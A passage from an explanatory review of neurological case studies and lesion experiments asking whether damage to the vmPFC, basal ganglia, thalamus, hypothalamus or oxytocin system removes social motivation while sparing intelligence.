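| Healthy people | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| People with other brain damage | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The people with vmPFC damage earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but roughly a quarter less for the stranger. They chose to work for the stranger less often, and when they did, they sometimes didn't squeeze hard enough. When they chose to work for themselves, they succeeded in 95% of rounds, compared with 87% when they chose to work for the stranger. Healthy people succeeded in about 98% and 97%, respectively.

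Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality", because the patients agreed to help but then didn't try hard enough. This part of the result is less certain, since the difference in force between the two kinds of rounds was not reliably larger in the vmPFC group than in the group with other brain damage.

To measure how much effort put people off, the researchers fitted several equations to their choices. The best was

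V = R − K × E²

R is the reward, E is the effort, and V is what the offer is worth to the person after accounting for the effort. The larger K is, the more the effort puts them off. Each person had one K for themselves and another for the stranger.

Suppose we number the effort levels from 2 (30% of maximum force) to 6 (70%), and an offer pays 8 credits for effort level 5. With a K of 0.2, the offer is worth 8 − 0.2 × 25 = 3 credits, which is better than the one credit for resting. With a K of 0.4, it is worth −2 credits, and the person will usually rest. The groups differed by about this much in their K for the stranger, which was 2.18 times as high in people with vmPFC damage as in people with other brain damage. The two groups' values of K for themselves were nearly equal.

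All three groups were less willing to work for the stranger than for themselves, so vmPFC damage widened an ordinary gap. The word "necessary" in the study's title is too strong if it means that people can't want to help without an intact vmPFC, since these patients still did a good deal of work for an anonymous stranger. But most of them had probably lost only part of the region, so the study doesn't show how they would behave without any of it.

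The researchers chose groups that did not differ in apathy, a general lack of motivation, which may also have affected the result. This choice makes it easier to isolate the wish to help others, but it may have excluded patients whose damage had made them less motivated in general. The patients they included show that a person can lose some motivation to help others while keeping the motivation to help themselves.

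### Damage near the midline and damage further out

With 25 patients, Lockwood and colleagues could also test whether the exact position of the damage mattered. They divided the brain into small cubes. For each cube where at least five patients had damage, they compared those patients with the rest.

People with damage to the medial part, where the two hemispheres face each other, tended to be less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Those with damage to a more lateral part, on the underside of the frontal lobe, tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that these areas have different functions, which might explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found that people with vmPFC damage were less generous than other people, while one found that they were more willing to cooperate with a group.

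The finding about lateral damage comes from an analysis that included only people with vmPFC damage, so it doesn't show that lateral damage makes anyone kinder than a healthy person. Lateral damage may not have any effect on helping. If medial damage reduces helping, patients with mostly lateral damage will look helpful by comparison because their medial tissue is less damaged.

The finding about medial damage is firmer, because that comparison included 20 patients with lesions outside the vmPFC. The researchers call the behaviour of people with medial damage "antisocial", but these people only turned down more chances to earn money for a stranger, and did not lie, steal or hurt anyone.

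### Choosing to feel

In September 2026 Scheffer and colleagues published *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, whose result seems to contradict Lockwood's. They used the same card task as in their amygdala study, in which people choose between sharing someone's feelings and doing something less empathic. They tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people, and predicted that the vmPFC group would choose empathy least often. The table shows how often each group chose empathy in the two versions of the task, and how much effort they said each deck took in the affective version.

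| Group | Chose empathy, affective version | Chose empathy, cognitive version | Effort of "feel" | Effort of "describe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 47% | 33% | 2.88 | 2.46 |
| Other brain damage | 44% | 33% | 3.08 | 2.96 |
| Healthy | 37% | 31% | 3.44 | 2.28 |

People with vmPFC damage chose empathy at least as often as the others, although the study had so few participants that it could reliably detect only large differences. For the affective version, a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from 8 percentage points below the healthy group to 28 points above it. If vmPFC damage had reduced these choices by 27%, as it reduced the credits earned for the stranger, the rate would have been about 10 points below the healthy group's, which is outside this interval. The cognitive version doesn't rule out a drop of that size,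 because its results are compatible with a drop of up to 15 points.

Both studies can be right, because choosing to feel is different from making an effort to help. Picking "feel" gives the child in the photograph nothing, and its only downside for the participant is that it may be upsetting. In Lockwood's task, the stranger got one credit if the participant rested and could get more only if the participant squeezed.

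Choosing "feel" may even have been easier for the patients than for other people. Healthy participants said it took much more effort than describing the child's appearance, while people with vmPFC damage reported only a small difference. If trying to share a child's sadness doesn't make someone very sad, they have less reason to avoid it. Scheffer and his colleagues similarly suggest that these patients may be willing to empathise but then lack the bodily reaction that turns empathy into concern and help.

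An earlier experiment they describe supports this. Participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Healthy people offered more to partners they believed were suffering, but people with vmPFC damage did not.

People with psychopathy may have a different problem. In research that Scheffer and his colleagues cite, psychopathic offenders did not empathise spontaneously but could when researchers encouraged them, so they seem able to empathise but not inclined to. People with vmPFC damage may be inclined to empathise, at least when an experimenter offers them the choice, but they may be less able to do it and may help others less. This comparison is tentative, because Scheffer and his colleagues did not check how well their own 13 patients could read emotions, and seven of them had damage on only one side.

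Lockwood's task is the better measure of whether people want things to go well for others. Its results suggest that vmPFC damage in adulthood reduces this motivation but does not eliminate it. Neither study tested how the patients treat people they love.

### Roger

The insula is cortex hidden in the deep fold between the temporal lobe and the lobes above it, and it receives signals about the state of the body. The anterior cingulate is a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, around the front of the corpus callosum. In brain scans, both become active when people feel pain, see someone else in pain, or are excluded by a group. Some researchers concluded that these regions produce the suffering in pain and make empathy possible. Others thought people need the insula to be aware of themselves at all.

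In 1980, herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, destroyed much of the inner part of both hemispheres in a 28-year-old American man known as Roger, or patient R. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, estimate that he is missing about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate, counting both sides.

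Roger has also lost both amygdalae, and the infection damaged both hippocampi. The medial prefrontal cortex is gone on the right and partly destroyed on the left, where the remaining tissue looks abnormal. The brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal ganglia largely survived.

Roger's IQ was 106 in 1999, and he did well on most tests of attention and reasoning. His main problems are severe amnesia and a complete loss of smell and taste. He doesn't believe he has lost these senses. When researchers held a lemon under his nose, he could smell nothing while blindfolded, but as soon as he saw it, he said he could smell it.

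Philippi and colleagues tested his self-awareness in several ways. While he was busy with another task, they secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose. Fifteen minutes later, he saw himself in a mirror, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. He picked himself out of ordinary photographs without a mistake, including ones taken decades after his illness. When an interviewer asked what he would say if told that his mind was somebody else's, he replied, "When was the transplant?" His own touch tickled him less than a researcher's did, which suggests that his brain still distinguishes his own actions from other people's.

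Roger also suffers when he is in pain. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) asked him to keep his hand in ice-cold water for as long as he could bear it. He lasted 87 seconds on average, while 29 healthy men lasted about 185 seconds. He rated the pain as extremely unpleasant, well above most of the other men's ratings, which is good evidence that he can find pain very unpleasant with almost no insula or anterior cingulate. The comparison is not good evidence that his injury made him more sensitive, because the other men were much younger, with an average age of 29 against Roger's 55.

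Earlier operations had suggested that the anterior cingulate helps make pain unpleasant. From the 1950s, surgeons destroyed small parts of it to relieve severe chronic pain, and patients often said they still felt the pain but minded it less. Most studies of these operations lacked proper comparison groups. When researchers tested two such patients with painful heat or cold, both found the stimuli more intense and more unpleasant after surgery. Feinstein and colleagues therefore suggest that these regions help regulate pain instead of producing it.

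Roger is also sociable. He was reserved before his illness, but his mother and sister now rate him as extraverted and very agreeable, though not conscientious. He describes himself as introverted, perhaps because his amnesia keeps him from updating his self-image. He jokes constantly and adapts his jokes to his listeners. He tells dirty jokes to men, but never when women are present. When an experimenter asked permission to tickle his armpits, he asked, "Got a towel?", apparently because he was sweating and thought the experimenter might mind.

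Roger's case is strong evidence that a person can want company without most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala, and with very little healthy medial prefrontal cortex. Byrnes's theory predicts this, since Roger's hypothalamus and brainstem survived. Roger also kept his initiative. Some people lose theirs after damage to the anterior cingulate and the motor area next to it, but that motor area is intact in Roger.

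Whether he cares about other people's welfare is less clear. Some of his friendliness could come from a lack of caution, since he readily approaches strangers, as S.M. does. He defined compassion as "your love for others", but people can define a feeling they don't have. The pain experiment measured only his own pain. Lockwood's task would be a better test because it measures whether people will make an effort to earn credits for a stranger, and someone can enjoy a stranger's company without being willing to do that.

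## The basal ganglia and thalamus

Roger lost large parts of both hemispheres and still enjoys company, but his basal ganglia largely survived. Much smaller injuries to the basal ganglia on both sides can leave a person lying awake for hours without doing or, by their own account, thinking anything.

### The loop and the dopamine signal

The cortex sends signals to the striatum, the striatum to the pallidum, the pallidum to the thalamus, and the thalamus back to the region of cortex where the loop began. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes five such loops that run side by side. One begins in the anterior cingulate, passes through the lower parts of the striatum and pallidum, and also receives signals from the amygdala and hippocampus. Habib thinks this loop turns the emotional value of a goal into action.

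The inner part of the pallidum constantly inhibits the thalamus. A "go" pathway from the striatum lifts this inhibition for one action, and a "no-go" pathway strengthens it for others, so a person can reach for a cup without also standing up.

Dopamine teaches the striatum which actions are worth releasing. *Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease* credits Schultz with showing, in monkeys, that dopamine signals a prediction error:

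prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If a monkey expects two drops of juice and gets five, the prediction error is +3 and dopamine rises briefly. If it gets none, the error is −2 and dopamine dips. A rise strengthens the connections that led to the action, which makes the monkey more likely to repeat it. Dopamine also seems to affect how hard an animal will work for a reward it already knows about. A dopamine shortage could therefore make someone passive even if they remember what they like.

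### Auto-activation deficit

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a 25-year-old businessman who had become inactive after a wasp sting led to brain damage. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) reports that the man lay awake on his bed for hours and showed no interest in anybody, but could play high-level bridge when someone prompted him. Schmidt and colleagues call the condition auto-activation deficit. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, particularly the pallidum. All had lost their drive but kept their intellect.

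Habib describes a 19-year-old Corsican woman whose pallida were both damaged by carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she was badly sunburnt on a beach when the shade of her umbrella moved and she stayed where she was. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, apparently describing the same woman, adds that she felt the heat but made no effort to avoid it.

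The table shows five people with damage on both sides of the brain. Three are from Habib's paper. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes K.D., and *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes L.D. The caudate nucleus and the putamen are the two main parts of the striatum.

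| Patient and cause | Main damage | Tests of thinking | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired police officer, 64; small strokes | Caudate nucleus | Normal, except for moderate trouble with two frontal-lobe tests | No plans or wishes; no concern for relatives or himself |
| Professor, 60; small strokes | Front part of the caudate nucleus | High intellectual level, intact memory; failed a card-sorting test | No interests or appetite; unchanged after seven years |
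| K.D., 41; strokes | Part of the inner pallidum | Verbal and performance IQ normal; no figures | Lost interest in friends, work and music |
| L.D., 26; cardiac arrest after a heroin overdose | Putamen and upper pallidum | Verbal score 79, later 84; nonverbal reasoning 99, later 92 | No drive or feelings at first; much better after three years |
| Travelling salesman, 58; stroke | Small part of the thalamus | Impaired at first, recovered within a year | Indifferent to visitors, gifts and his business; unchanged after a year |

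L.D. is the only one of these patients whose doctors report IQ scores. His scores are hard to interpret because he had eight years of schooling, spent 15 days in a coma, and his earlier IQ is unknown. For the others, the claim that intelligence survived depends on their doctors' summaries.

An IQ test also can't detect most of this disability, because the examiner sets every task. The only test the professor failed was card sorting, in which a person has to discover an unstated rule by learning after each card whether they were right. After 50 attempts, he had not found the first rule. The striatum is thought to support learning from this kind of feedback, so the damage may have reduced his ability to learn as well as his drive.

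Damage in these places does not always cause apathy. In one series that Habib cites, 15 of 25 people with strokes in the caudate nucleus had lost initiative. *Secondary parkinsonism associated with focal brain lesions* notes that CT scans show similar changes in people without symptoms and in people made ill by carbon monoxide. Movement problems are also common. Bhatia and Marsden (1994) reviewed 240 published patients in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, and 36% had dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions).

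### Whether they can't start or don't care

Laplane thought the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and that his patients became mentally inactive when this activation was lost. Brain scans of seven of his eight patients showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex. Habib thinks the problem starts earlier, with emotion. He cites the salesman, who recovered his memory and reasoning but remained indifferent. This is hard to explain if the whole frontal cortex had simply slowed down.

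Schmidt and colleagues tried to separate valuing a reward from acting on it. They compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine in the striatum. Participants squeezed a handgrip, either as hard as the researchers told them to or to win various sums of money. Both groups followed the instructions about equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the sums. But the people with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums, and the people with auto-activation deficit did not.

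Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of rewards. This is plausible, but sweating is a crude measure of wanting something, since people also sweat when they are startled or stressed. The comparison group had a disease that often causes apathy, so a skin response similar to theirs may not be normal.

Accounts of what these patients feel conflict. According to Scientific American, they feel hunger and pain but lack the will to react. But Habib's professor said he had no appetite and ate only "by principle", and the police officer ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his favourites. A 70-year-old teacher said her nephew's death would once have devastated her but was now "not such a big deal", whereas Schmidt and colleagues write that patients may react appropriately to good or bad news before returning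 to their neutral state.

The label may therefore cover more than one problem. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* summarises work by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, who distinguish emotional apathy, cognitive apathy and a failure of auto-activation. They link emotional apathy to the lower and inner prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, and cognitive apathy to the outer prefrontal cortex and the upper caudate nucleus. They suggest that auto-activation fails after damage to both inner pallida, to the middle of both thalami, or to the upper inner part of the prefrontal cortex.

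### K.D.

K.D. had been exuberant and outgoing before his strokes. He was not depressed afterwards and recovered physically within days, but he lost interest in other people, and his friends found him boring. He lost his job and lacked the motivation to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved flats he "couldn't be bothered" to set up his music system.

Adam and colleagues measured how strongly rewards affected his eye movements. In one test, a light turned from red to amber to green, and K.D. had to look at a target once it was green. If he moved his eyes t milliseconds after the light changed, he won

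reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

A player who moved 50 milliseconds after the light changed won about 91p, and one who moved after 250 milliseconds won about 12p. Moving too early cost 10p. Since people need about 200 milliseconds to react, a player could win large sums only by guessing when the light would change.

Thirteen healthy men moved early, before they could have reacted to the green light, in 42% of rounds, while K.D. did so in 8%. The researchers report this as a very large deficit, but the healthy men varied a lot. By Crawford and Howell's test, about one healthy man in 18 would move early as rarely as K.D. did.

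In another test, K.D. looked at targets on the left or right and was paid for only one side. Healthy people moved their eyes about 13 milliseconds faster towards the paid side, while K.D. was equally fast in both directions.

K.D. then took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Within an hour, he moved 27 milliseconds faster towards the paying side, and by the end of the traffic-light session he was moving early in 43% of rounds. Levodopa had no such effect on healthy volunteers. Months later, he stopped taking it for four weeks. His winnings fell, and he no longer moved significantly faster towards the paying side. When he took ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, both improvements returned, and he won as much per round as the best healthy player.

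His interest in people and work returned too. On ropinirole he talked more spontaneously, reported better social interactions and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, the top of the normal range.

K.D.'s response to rewards changed when he stopped and restarted treatment. This is good evidence that the drugs affected it, because gains from practice or natural recovery would not have reversed. The evidence about his social life is weaker, because he and his doctors presumably knew when he was taking a drug, and Adam and colleagues give no apathy score for the weeks when he wasn't. Neither test involved rewards for anyone else.

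If dopamine did restore his sociability, the strokes had probably not erased his reasons for wanting company, since he did not have to learn to like people again. The lesions also spared part of the inner pallidum on each side and left the striatum intact, so the drugs still had tissue to act on. L.D. took levodopa but did not benefit.

K.D.'s case also conflicts with the simple view that the pallidum only restrains action, because damage to it should then make a person do too much. Adam and colleagues suggest that his lesions partly disconnected the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, which help to value rewards. They estimated the connections from scans of 12 healthy men and found that the part of the pallidum damaged in K.D. connects more strongly to these areas than to the motor cortex.

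Other evidence suggests a looser link between apathy and sensitivity to rewards. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson’s disease patients with and without apathy* found that the pupils of more apathetic patients responded less to rewards, but only when patients were taking dopamine drugs and had to make a fast eye movement to win.

### Drive without planning, and planning without drive

L.D.'s recovery shows that drive can return while some of the abilities needed for thought remain impaired. Between 15 months and three years after his cardiac arrest, his scores for indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping and said he felt more. But he still had serious trouble with planning and flexible thinking, and needed help with complex activities.

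Riveros and colleagues attribute this to his damage being worse in the upper parts of the striatum and pallidum than in the lower parts. They cite two other patients with damage on both sides of the brain. One had lesions in the lower pallidum and lost drive but could still plan. The other had lesions in the upper pallidum and the opposite problem. This double dissociation is based on very few people, and L.D. also had some white matter damage and shrunken hippocampi.

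### Akinetic mutism

People with akinetic mutism are awake and follow moving things with their eyes, but they hardly speak or move, even though they are not paralysed. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* mentions that they may swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone. The usual sites of damage include the anterior cingulate, although Roger lost almost all of his anterior cingulate and talks constantly.

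An examiner can't measure the intelligence of someone who doesn't answer, so recovery is the main evidence that their intelligence survives. *Akinetic mutism with bithalamic infarction* (van Domburg, ten Donkelaar and Notermans, 1996) describes a 42-year-old man who developed akinetic mutism after a stroke in both thalami. He then had temporary amnesia, and eventually his only remaining problem was trouble looking down. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two patients who recovered quickly, and scans showed no lasting damage to the cingulate. Such cases show that a person can stop acting while the tissue needed for thought is intact, but they don't show that the person was thinking at the time.

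People with milder conditions describe having no wishes, rather than struggling to move. L.D., who at first spoke and acted only when prompted, said his mind was completely empty. When he improved, he reported more thoughts and feelings and said he had begun to dream again. Mr. M, who had a large tumour pressing on his basal ganglia, stopped swimming and sank to the bottom of his pool, knowing he was drowning. He kicked to the surface when his daughter dived in, and later told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore."

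### Whether social motivation is lost on its own

These patients lost social motivation along with nearly all their other motivation. K.D. lost interest in his friends, music and money. The salesman did not care about his relatives, his illness or his business. Mr. M's wife thought he would have starved without her. By contrast, the people with vmPFC damage in Lockwood's experiment worked about as hard as other participants when working for themselves, but less hard when working for a stranger.

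Thinking, starting to act and caring about a particular goal are therefore partly separate. K.D. could think but rarely started anything, while the vmPFC patients could think and act but were less motivated by another person's gain. A man who ignores his family after a stroke could have either problem, and doctors can tell which by checking whether he also neglects himself.

Riveros and colleagues mention a patient who became isolated and lost pleasure in things after a methadone overdose damaged his lower pallidum on both sides. His cognitive abilities were intact. But he also felt hopeless and guilty, so damage to the same structure can either remove almost all feeling or leave painful feelings.

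K.D.'s strokes spared the medial hypothalamus. If the hypothalamus supplies the innate drives, as Byrnes proposes, those drives are not enough to make an adult seek food or company when the basal ganglia do not work properly. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, which places the learned links between drives and situations mainly in the striatum. Damage there or further along the loop could weaken every kind of motivation at once.

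### The thalamus

In some people, a single vessel, the artery of Percheron, supplies the middle of both thalami, so one blockage can damage both sides. *Bilateral Thalamic Ischemic Stroke Secondary to Occlusion of the Artery of Percheron* cites a series of 16 patients with strokes in this area. Thirteen had lasting memory problems and apathy, and eight were less alert than normal. But in another series of 18 patients, 61% returned to their normal daily activities.

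*Artery of Percheron infarction with persistent amnesia* describes a 40-year-old woman who could neither form new memories nor recall many old ones, and who hardly improved in a year. People she met did not easily notice her amnesia because her social skills and short-term memory were relatively intact. Nys and colleagues studied a patient whose long-term memory and most planning abilities were still severely impaired six months after a similar stroke. Losses this broad amount to dementia if they last.

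The American Karen Ann Quinlan is the most famous person with severe thalamic damage. Her heart and breathing stopped in 1975, and she lived for ten more years without regaining consciousness. Kinney, Korein and colleagues (1994), in *Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, found the worst damage on both sides of the thalamus, not in the cortex, where they had expected it. The brainstem and the parts of the hypothalamus that keep a person awake were relatively intact.

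Kinney and colleagues inferred from Karen Ann Quinlan's case that the thalamus is critical for awareness. Havton, Ohara and colleagues, in *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, objected that the microscope work relied on qualitative judgements of how much tissue had been lost. Quinlan also had scars in both sides of the cortex and damage to the cerebellum and basal ganglia, so her case can't establish the effect of losing the thalamus alone. Her brainstem and most of her hypothalamus still worked, but she showed no sign of thought.

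None of these cases shows general intelligence without a thalamus. The salesman regained his cognitive abilities, but he had lost only a small part of his thalamus on each side. People with one hemisphere still have one working thalamus, and the French civil servant's thalamus had probably only shifted position. K.D. and L.D. don't show that people can do without the basal ganglia either, since both kept much of theirs.

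A person with no thalamus would be a poor test of what the cortex can do alone, because almost no signals from the eyes, ears or skin would reach the cortex. It would have little to learn from, however good its learning algorithm was.

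## The hypothalamus and brainstem

Karen Ann Quinlan survived for ten years with a badly damaged thalamus because her brainstem still worked. The lower brainstem sets the rhythm of breathing and adjusts the heart rate, and the upper brainstem keeps the cortex awake. The hypothalamus regulates the hormones that the pituitary gland releases into the blood.

Doctors know of nobody who has lived long without a hypothalamus or without a brainstem. A person who loses the whole brainstem stops breathing, and British doctors treat the permanent loss of its functions as death. Drugs can replace many of the hormones that the hypothalamus controls, but not its moment-to-moment regulation of temperature, thirst and sleep. The evidence therefore comes from patients with partial damage, and it leaves out those with the worst damage, who died before they could be tested.

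Byrnes places the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the core of what he calls the Steering Subsystem. If he is right, a small injury to a specific spot there could remove a social drive and leave intelligence intact.

### Locked in or unconscious

In locked-in syndrome, a stroke usually destroys the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, on both sides. The fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the body run through this area, so the person can no longer speak or move their limbs. Most can still blink and look up and down, because the cells that control vertical eye movements lie higher up, in the midbrain.

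The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had locked-in syndrome, dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. He describes spending Father's Day with his children and being unable to touch his son. In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested ten people with the syndrome, using questions they could answer with their eyes. Those with damage only in the brainstem did about as well as healthy people.

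Damage a little further back can instead cause a coma. In 2016, David Fischer and colleagues compared the lesions of 12 people whose brainstem injuries had put them in a coma with those of 24 people who had stayed conscious. Ten of the 12 had damage in one small area towards the back of the upper pons, but only one of the 24 did.

A person therefore needs part of the upper brainstem to think, but this doesn't mean that reasoning happens there. In a coma, the cortex may be intact but not receive the signals that keep it active. Locked-in syndrome and coma reveal little about where social drives come from, because Bauby's stroke blocked his movements but left his drives intact, and a coma abolishes all behaviour.

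### A tumour beside the hypothalamus

Craniopharyngioma is a rare tumour that grows near the pituitary stalk and often presses on or invades the hypothalamus. Doctors diagnose one or two cases per million people each year, and 30 to 50% of the patients are children or adolescents. The tumour is benign in the sense that it doesn't spread through the body, but it and the surgery to remove it can damage the hypothalamus, often on both sides because the tumour grows near the midline.

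Many people with this hypothalamic damage feel hungry soon after a meal, use less energy than before and become severely obese. Hypothalamic damage can therefore strengthen a drive, presumably by destroying cells that normally suppress it. These people are also often tired and sleepy during the day.

Patients treated for childhood craniopharyngioma often keep their intelligence. *Prevalence of Neurobehavioral, Social, and Emotional Dysfunction in Patients Treated for Childhood Craniopharyngioma*, a systematic review, cites several studies that found normal IQ scores and normal verbal memory. It estimates that between a third and a half of patients have trouble with social life, school or relationships, and withdrawal is common. Many are more impaired socially and emotionally than intellectually. However, *Quality of life, morbidity, mortality, and long-term prognosis after craniopharyngioma*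 lists lasting problems that some patients have with attention, planning, working memory and memory for events.

Some relatives have complained that patients became less empathetic. This led Özyurt, Mehren and colleagues (2020), in *Social Cognition in Patients With Hypothalamic-Pituitary Tumors*, to compare 29 people who had developed the tumour in childhood with 34 healthy people. Of the 29 patients, 22 had damage to the hypothalamus, and in 17 of those the damage extended to both its front and back. Not everyone took every test.

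In the first test, actors spoke nonsense sentences in an emotional tone, and participants picked the emotion from a wheel. They also got credit for a closely related emotion, such as rage instead of irritation. In the second, they saw two computer-generated faces and chose the more trustworthy one. In the third, they watched a film about four people meeting for dinner, which paused 46 times for a multiple-choice question about what a character thought, felt or intended. The researchers counted answers that attributed too few thoughts, feelings or intentions to the characters, or none. The table shows the median scores.

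| Test | Hypothalamic damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in voices, correct | 52% (12 people) | 60% (29 people) |
| Trustworthy faces, correct | 77% (15 people) | 83% (32 people) |
| Film, answers with too little or no mental life | 7 (17 people) | 3 (31 people) |

The evidence is strongest for the film. The difference for voices was only just significant, and would not have been significant after correction for the three main tests. The difference for faces could easily be due to chance.

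### What else could explain the patients' problems

To isolate the effect of hypothalamic damage, a researcher would compare people with and without it who had the same tumour and treatment. Özyurt and colleagues had planned this comparison, but only four or five people without hypothalamic damage took each of the two tests that showed a difference. These people's scores resembled those of healthy people, which gives some support to the theory that the hypothalamus matters but is far from conclusive.

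Among the patients, greater hypothalamic damage was also strongly correlated with more errors about the film (0.74). But the patients with more damage had the largest tumours and included all seven known to have had hydrocephalus, either of which could have contributed to the errors.

Surgery is the hardest factor to rule out. Surgeons went in through the skull in 20 of the 22 patients whose records describe the operation, often passing beneath or beside the frontal lobes. Scans of 24 patients showed lasting frontal abnormalities in 13, mostly small and near the surgeon's route. Since damage to the lower frontal lobes can change social behaviour by itself, hypothalamic damage may not explain all the errors.

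Radiotherapy is a less likely explanation. Patients who had received it did worse on the voice test but not on the other tests, and radiotherapy was about equally common in people with and without hypothalamic damage. Fatigue also seems unlikely, because the patients' errors were no more concentrated towards the end of testing than healthy people's. None of the patients who completed the depression questionnaire had moderate or severe symptoms.

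Obesity and hormones could still contribute to withdrawal in everyday life. The patients with hypothalamic damage had a median body mass index 5.5 standard deviations above the average for their age and sex. A teenager who is that heavy, sleeps badly and takes several replacement hormones may stay at home for reasons other than not wanting friends. Other children may also exclude them.

The tests measured whether patients could understand other people, not whether they cared about them. Research on adults has the same limitation. *The psychological impact of adult-onset craniopharyngioma* cites three studies in which people who got the tumour as adults, some of them grouped with other pituitary patients, recognised emotions less well than healthy people. The results for inferring other people's beliefs were mixed.

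### Oxytocin and MDMA

A narrower kind of damage affects vasopressin and oxytocin, two hormones made by neighbouring neurons in the hypothalamus. Vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water. Oxytocin causes contractions in labour and the release of breast milk, and in the brain it affects attachment, fear and the response to other people. Some of the neurons that make oxytocin send it to the pituitary, which releases it into the blood. Others release it in the amygdala, hippocampus and other parts of the brain.

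People who cannot make or release enough vasopressin urinate a great deal and are constantly thirsty. Desmopressin treats these symptoms, but many patients remain anxious or have difficulty describing their feelings. In *Oxytocin in response to MDMA provocation test in patients with arginine vasopressin deficiency*, Atila, Holze and colleagues (2023) suspected that these patients also lack oxytocin. A single blood test can't show this because oxytocin levels at rest are low and unreliable. The researchers therefore used MDMA (ecstasy), which makes healthy people release a lot of oxytocin and makes many users feel trusting and close to others.

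Fifteen patients and 15 healthy people of similar age, sex and weight took 100 milligrams of MDMA in one session and a placebo in another, at least two weeks apart. Neither the participants nor the staff assessing them knew which session used MDMA. The table shows median results for the MDMA session.

| Measure | Patients | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin before the drug (pg/ml) | 60 | 77 |
| Largest change in oxytocin (pg/ml) | +66 | +659 |
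| Anxiety before the drug | 31 | 30 |
| Anxiety three hours later | 30 | 24 |

MDMA raised oxytocin about eightfold in the healthy people but hardly changed it in the patients. The healthy people also reported feeling happier, more trusting, more talkative and more open, and these effects were weaker or absent in the patients. On an empathy test, the healthy people shared others' positive emotions more strongly on MDMA than on placebo, while the patients shared them less strongly. The study was too small to draw a firm conclusion from the empathy test.

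The drug clearly reached the patients' bodies, because their blood pressure and heart rate rose about as much as the healthy people's. But as well as feeling the social effects less, they gave lower ratings for feeling high, for stimulation and for feeling any effect at all. The missing oxytocin may explain this if MDMA's pleasures in general depend on it. Whatever damaged the patients' hypothalamus or pituitary may also have weakened their response to the drug in another way. Six of the 15 had a current or past tumour or cyst in the area, and seven lacked other pituitary hormones too.

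The amount of oxytocin missing inside the brain is also uncertain. If an injury disconnects the pituitary from the hypothalamus, little oxytocin will reach the blood, even if other neurons still release it in the amygdala. Atila and colleagues cite evidence that blood and brain levels rise together after stimulation, but that may not hold for people with this kind of injury.

Even if these patients lack oxytocin, they don't seem to lack social motivation altogether. Before taking any drug, they were more anxious than the healthy group and had more trouble describing their feelings, but the researchers had excluded people with major psychiatric illness, and nobody tested whether the patients sought company or helped others less. Their failure to feel unusually affectionate on MDMA doesn't show that they lack ordinary affection, such as love for their children.

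Replacing oxytocin would be a better test. After an operation on the pituitary region, one six-year-old became isolated and less interested in physical contact with the family. The parents reported that the child started playing with them again after treatment with an oxytocin nasal spray, but this was a single case with no placebo. *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency* (Atila, Leibnitz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a randomised, double-blind trial. *Oxytocin: a neglected hormone in pituitary disease*, a 2025 review, describes MDMA as a strong candidate for diagnosing oxytocin deficiency but notes that its effects on the heart and its legal status limit its use.

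### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, can bond with their partners without working oxytocin receptors. Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues showed this in 2023 by using gene editing to breed voles that lacked them. The females also gave birth and raised some of their pups. Earlier research had suggested that oxytocin was necessary for attachment, because voles given drugs that block the receptor often failed to form a preference for their partner.

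One possible explanation is that voles born without the receptor develop another way to bond, which adults that suddenly lose the use of it can't do. The drugs used in the earlier work may also have affected other receptors, such as those for vasopressin. In either case, a mammal can become attached to another without ever responding to oxytocin through its usual receptor. A person who loses the hormone as an adult is more like the voles given drugs than those born without the receptor, so the newer result doesn't prove that such a person would be unaffected.

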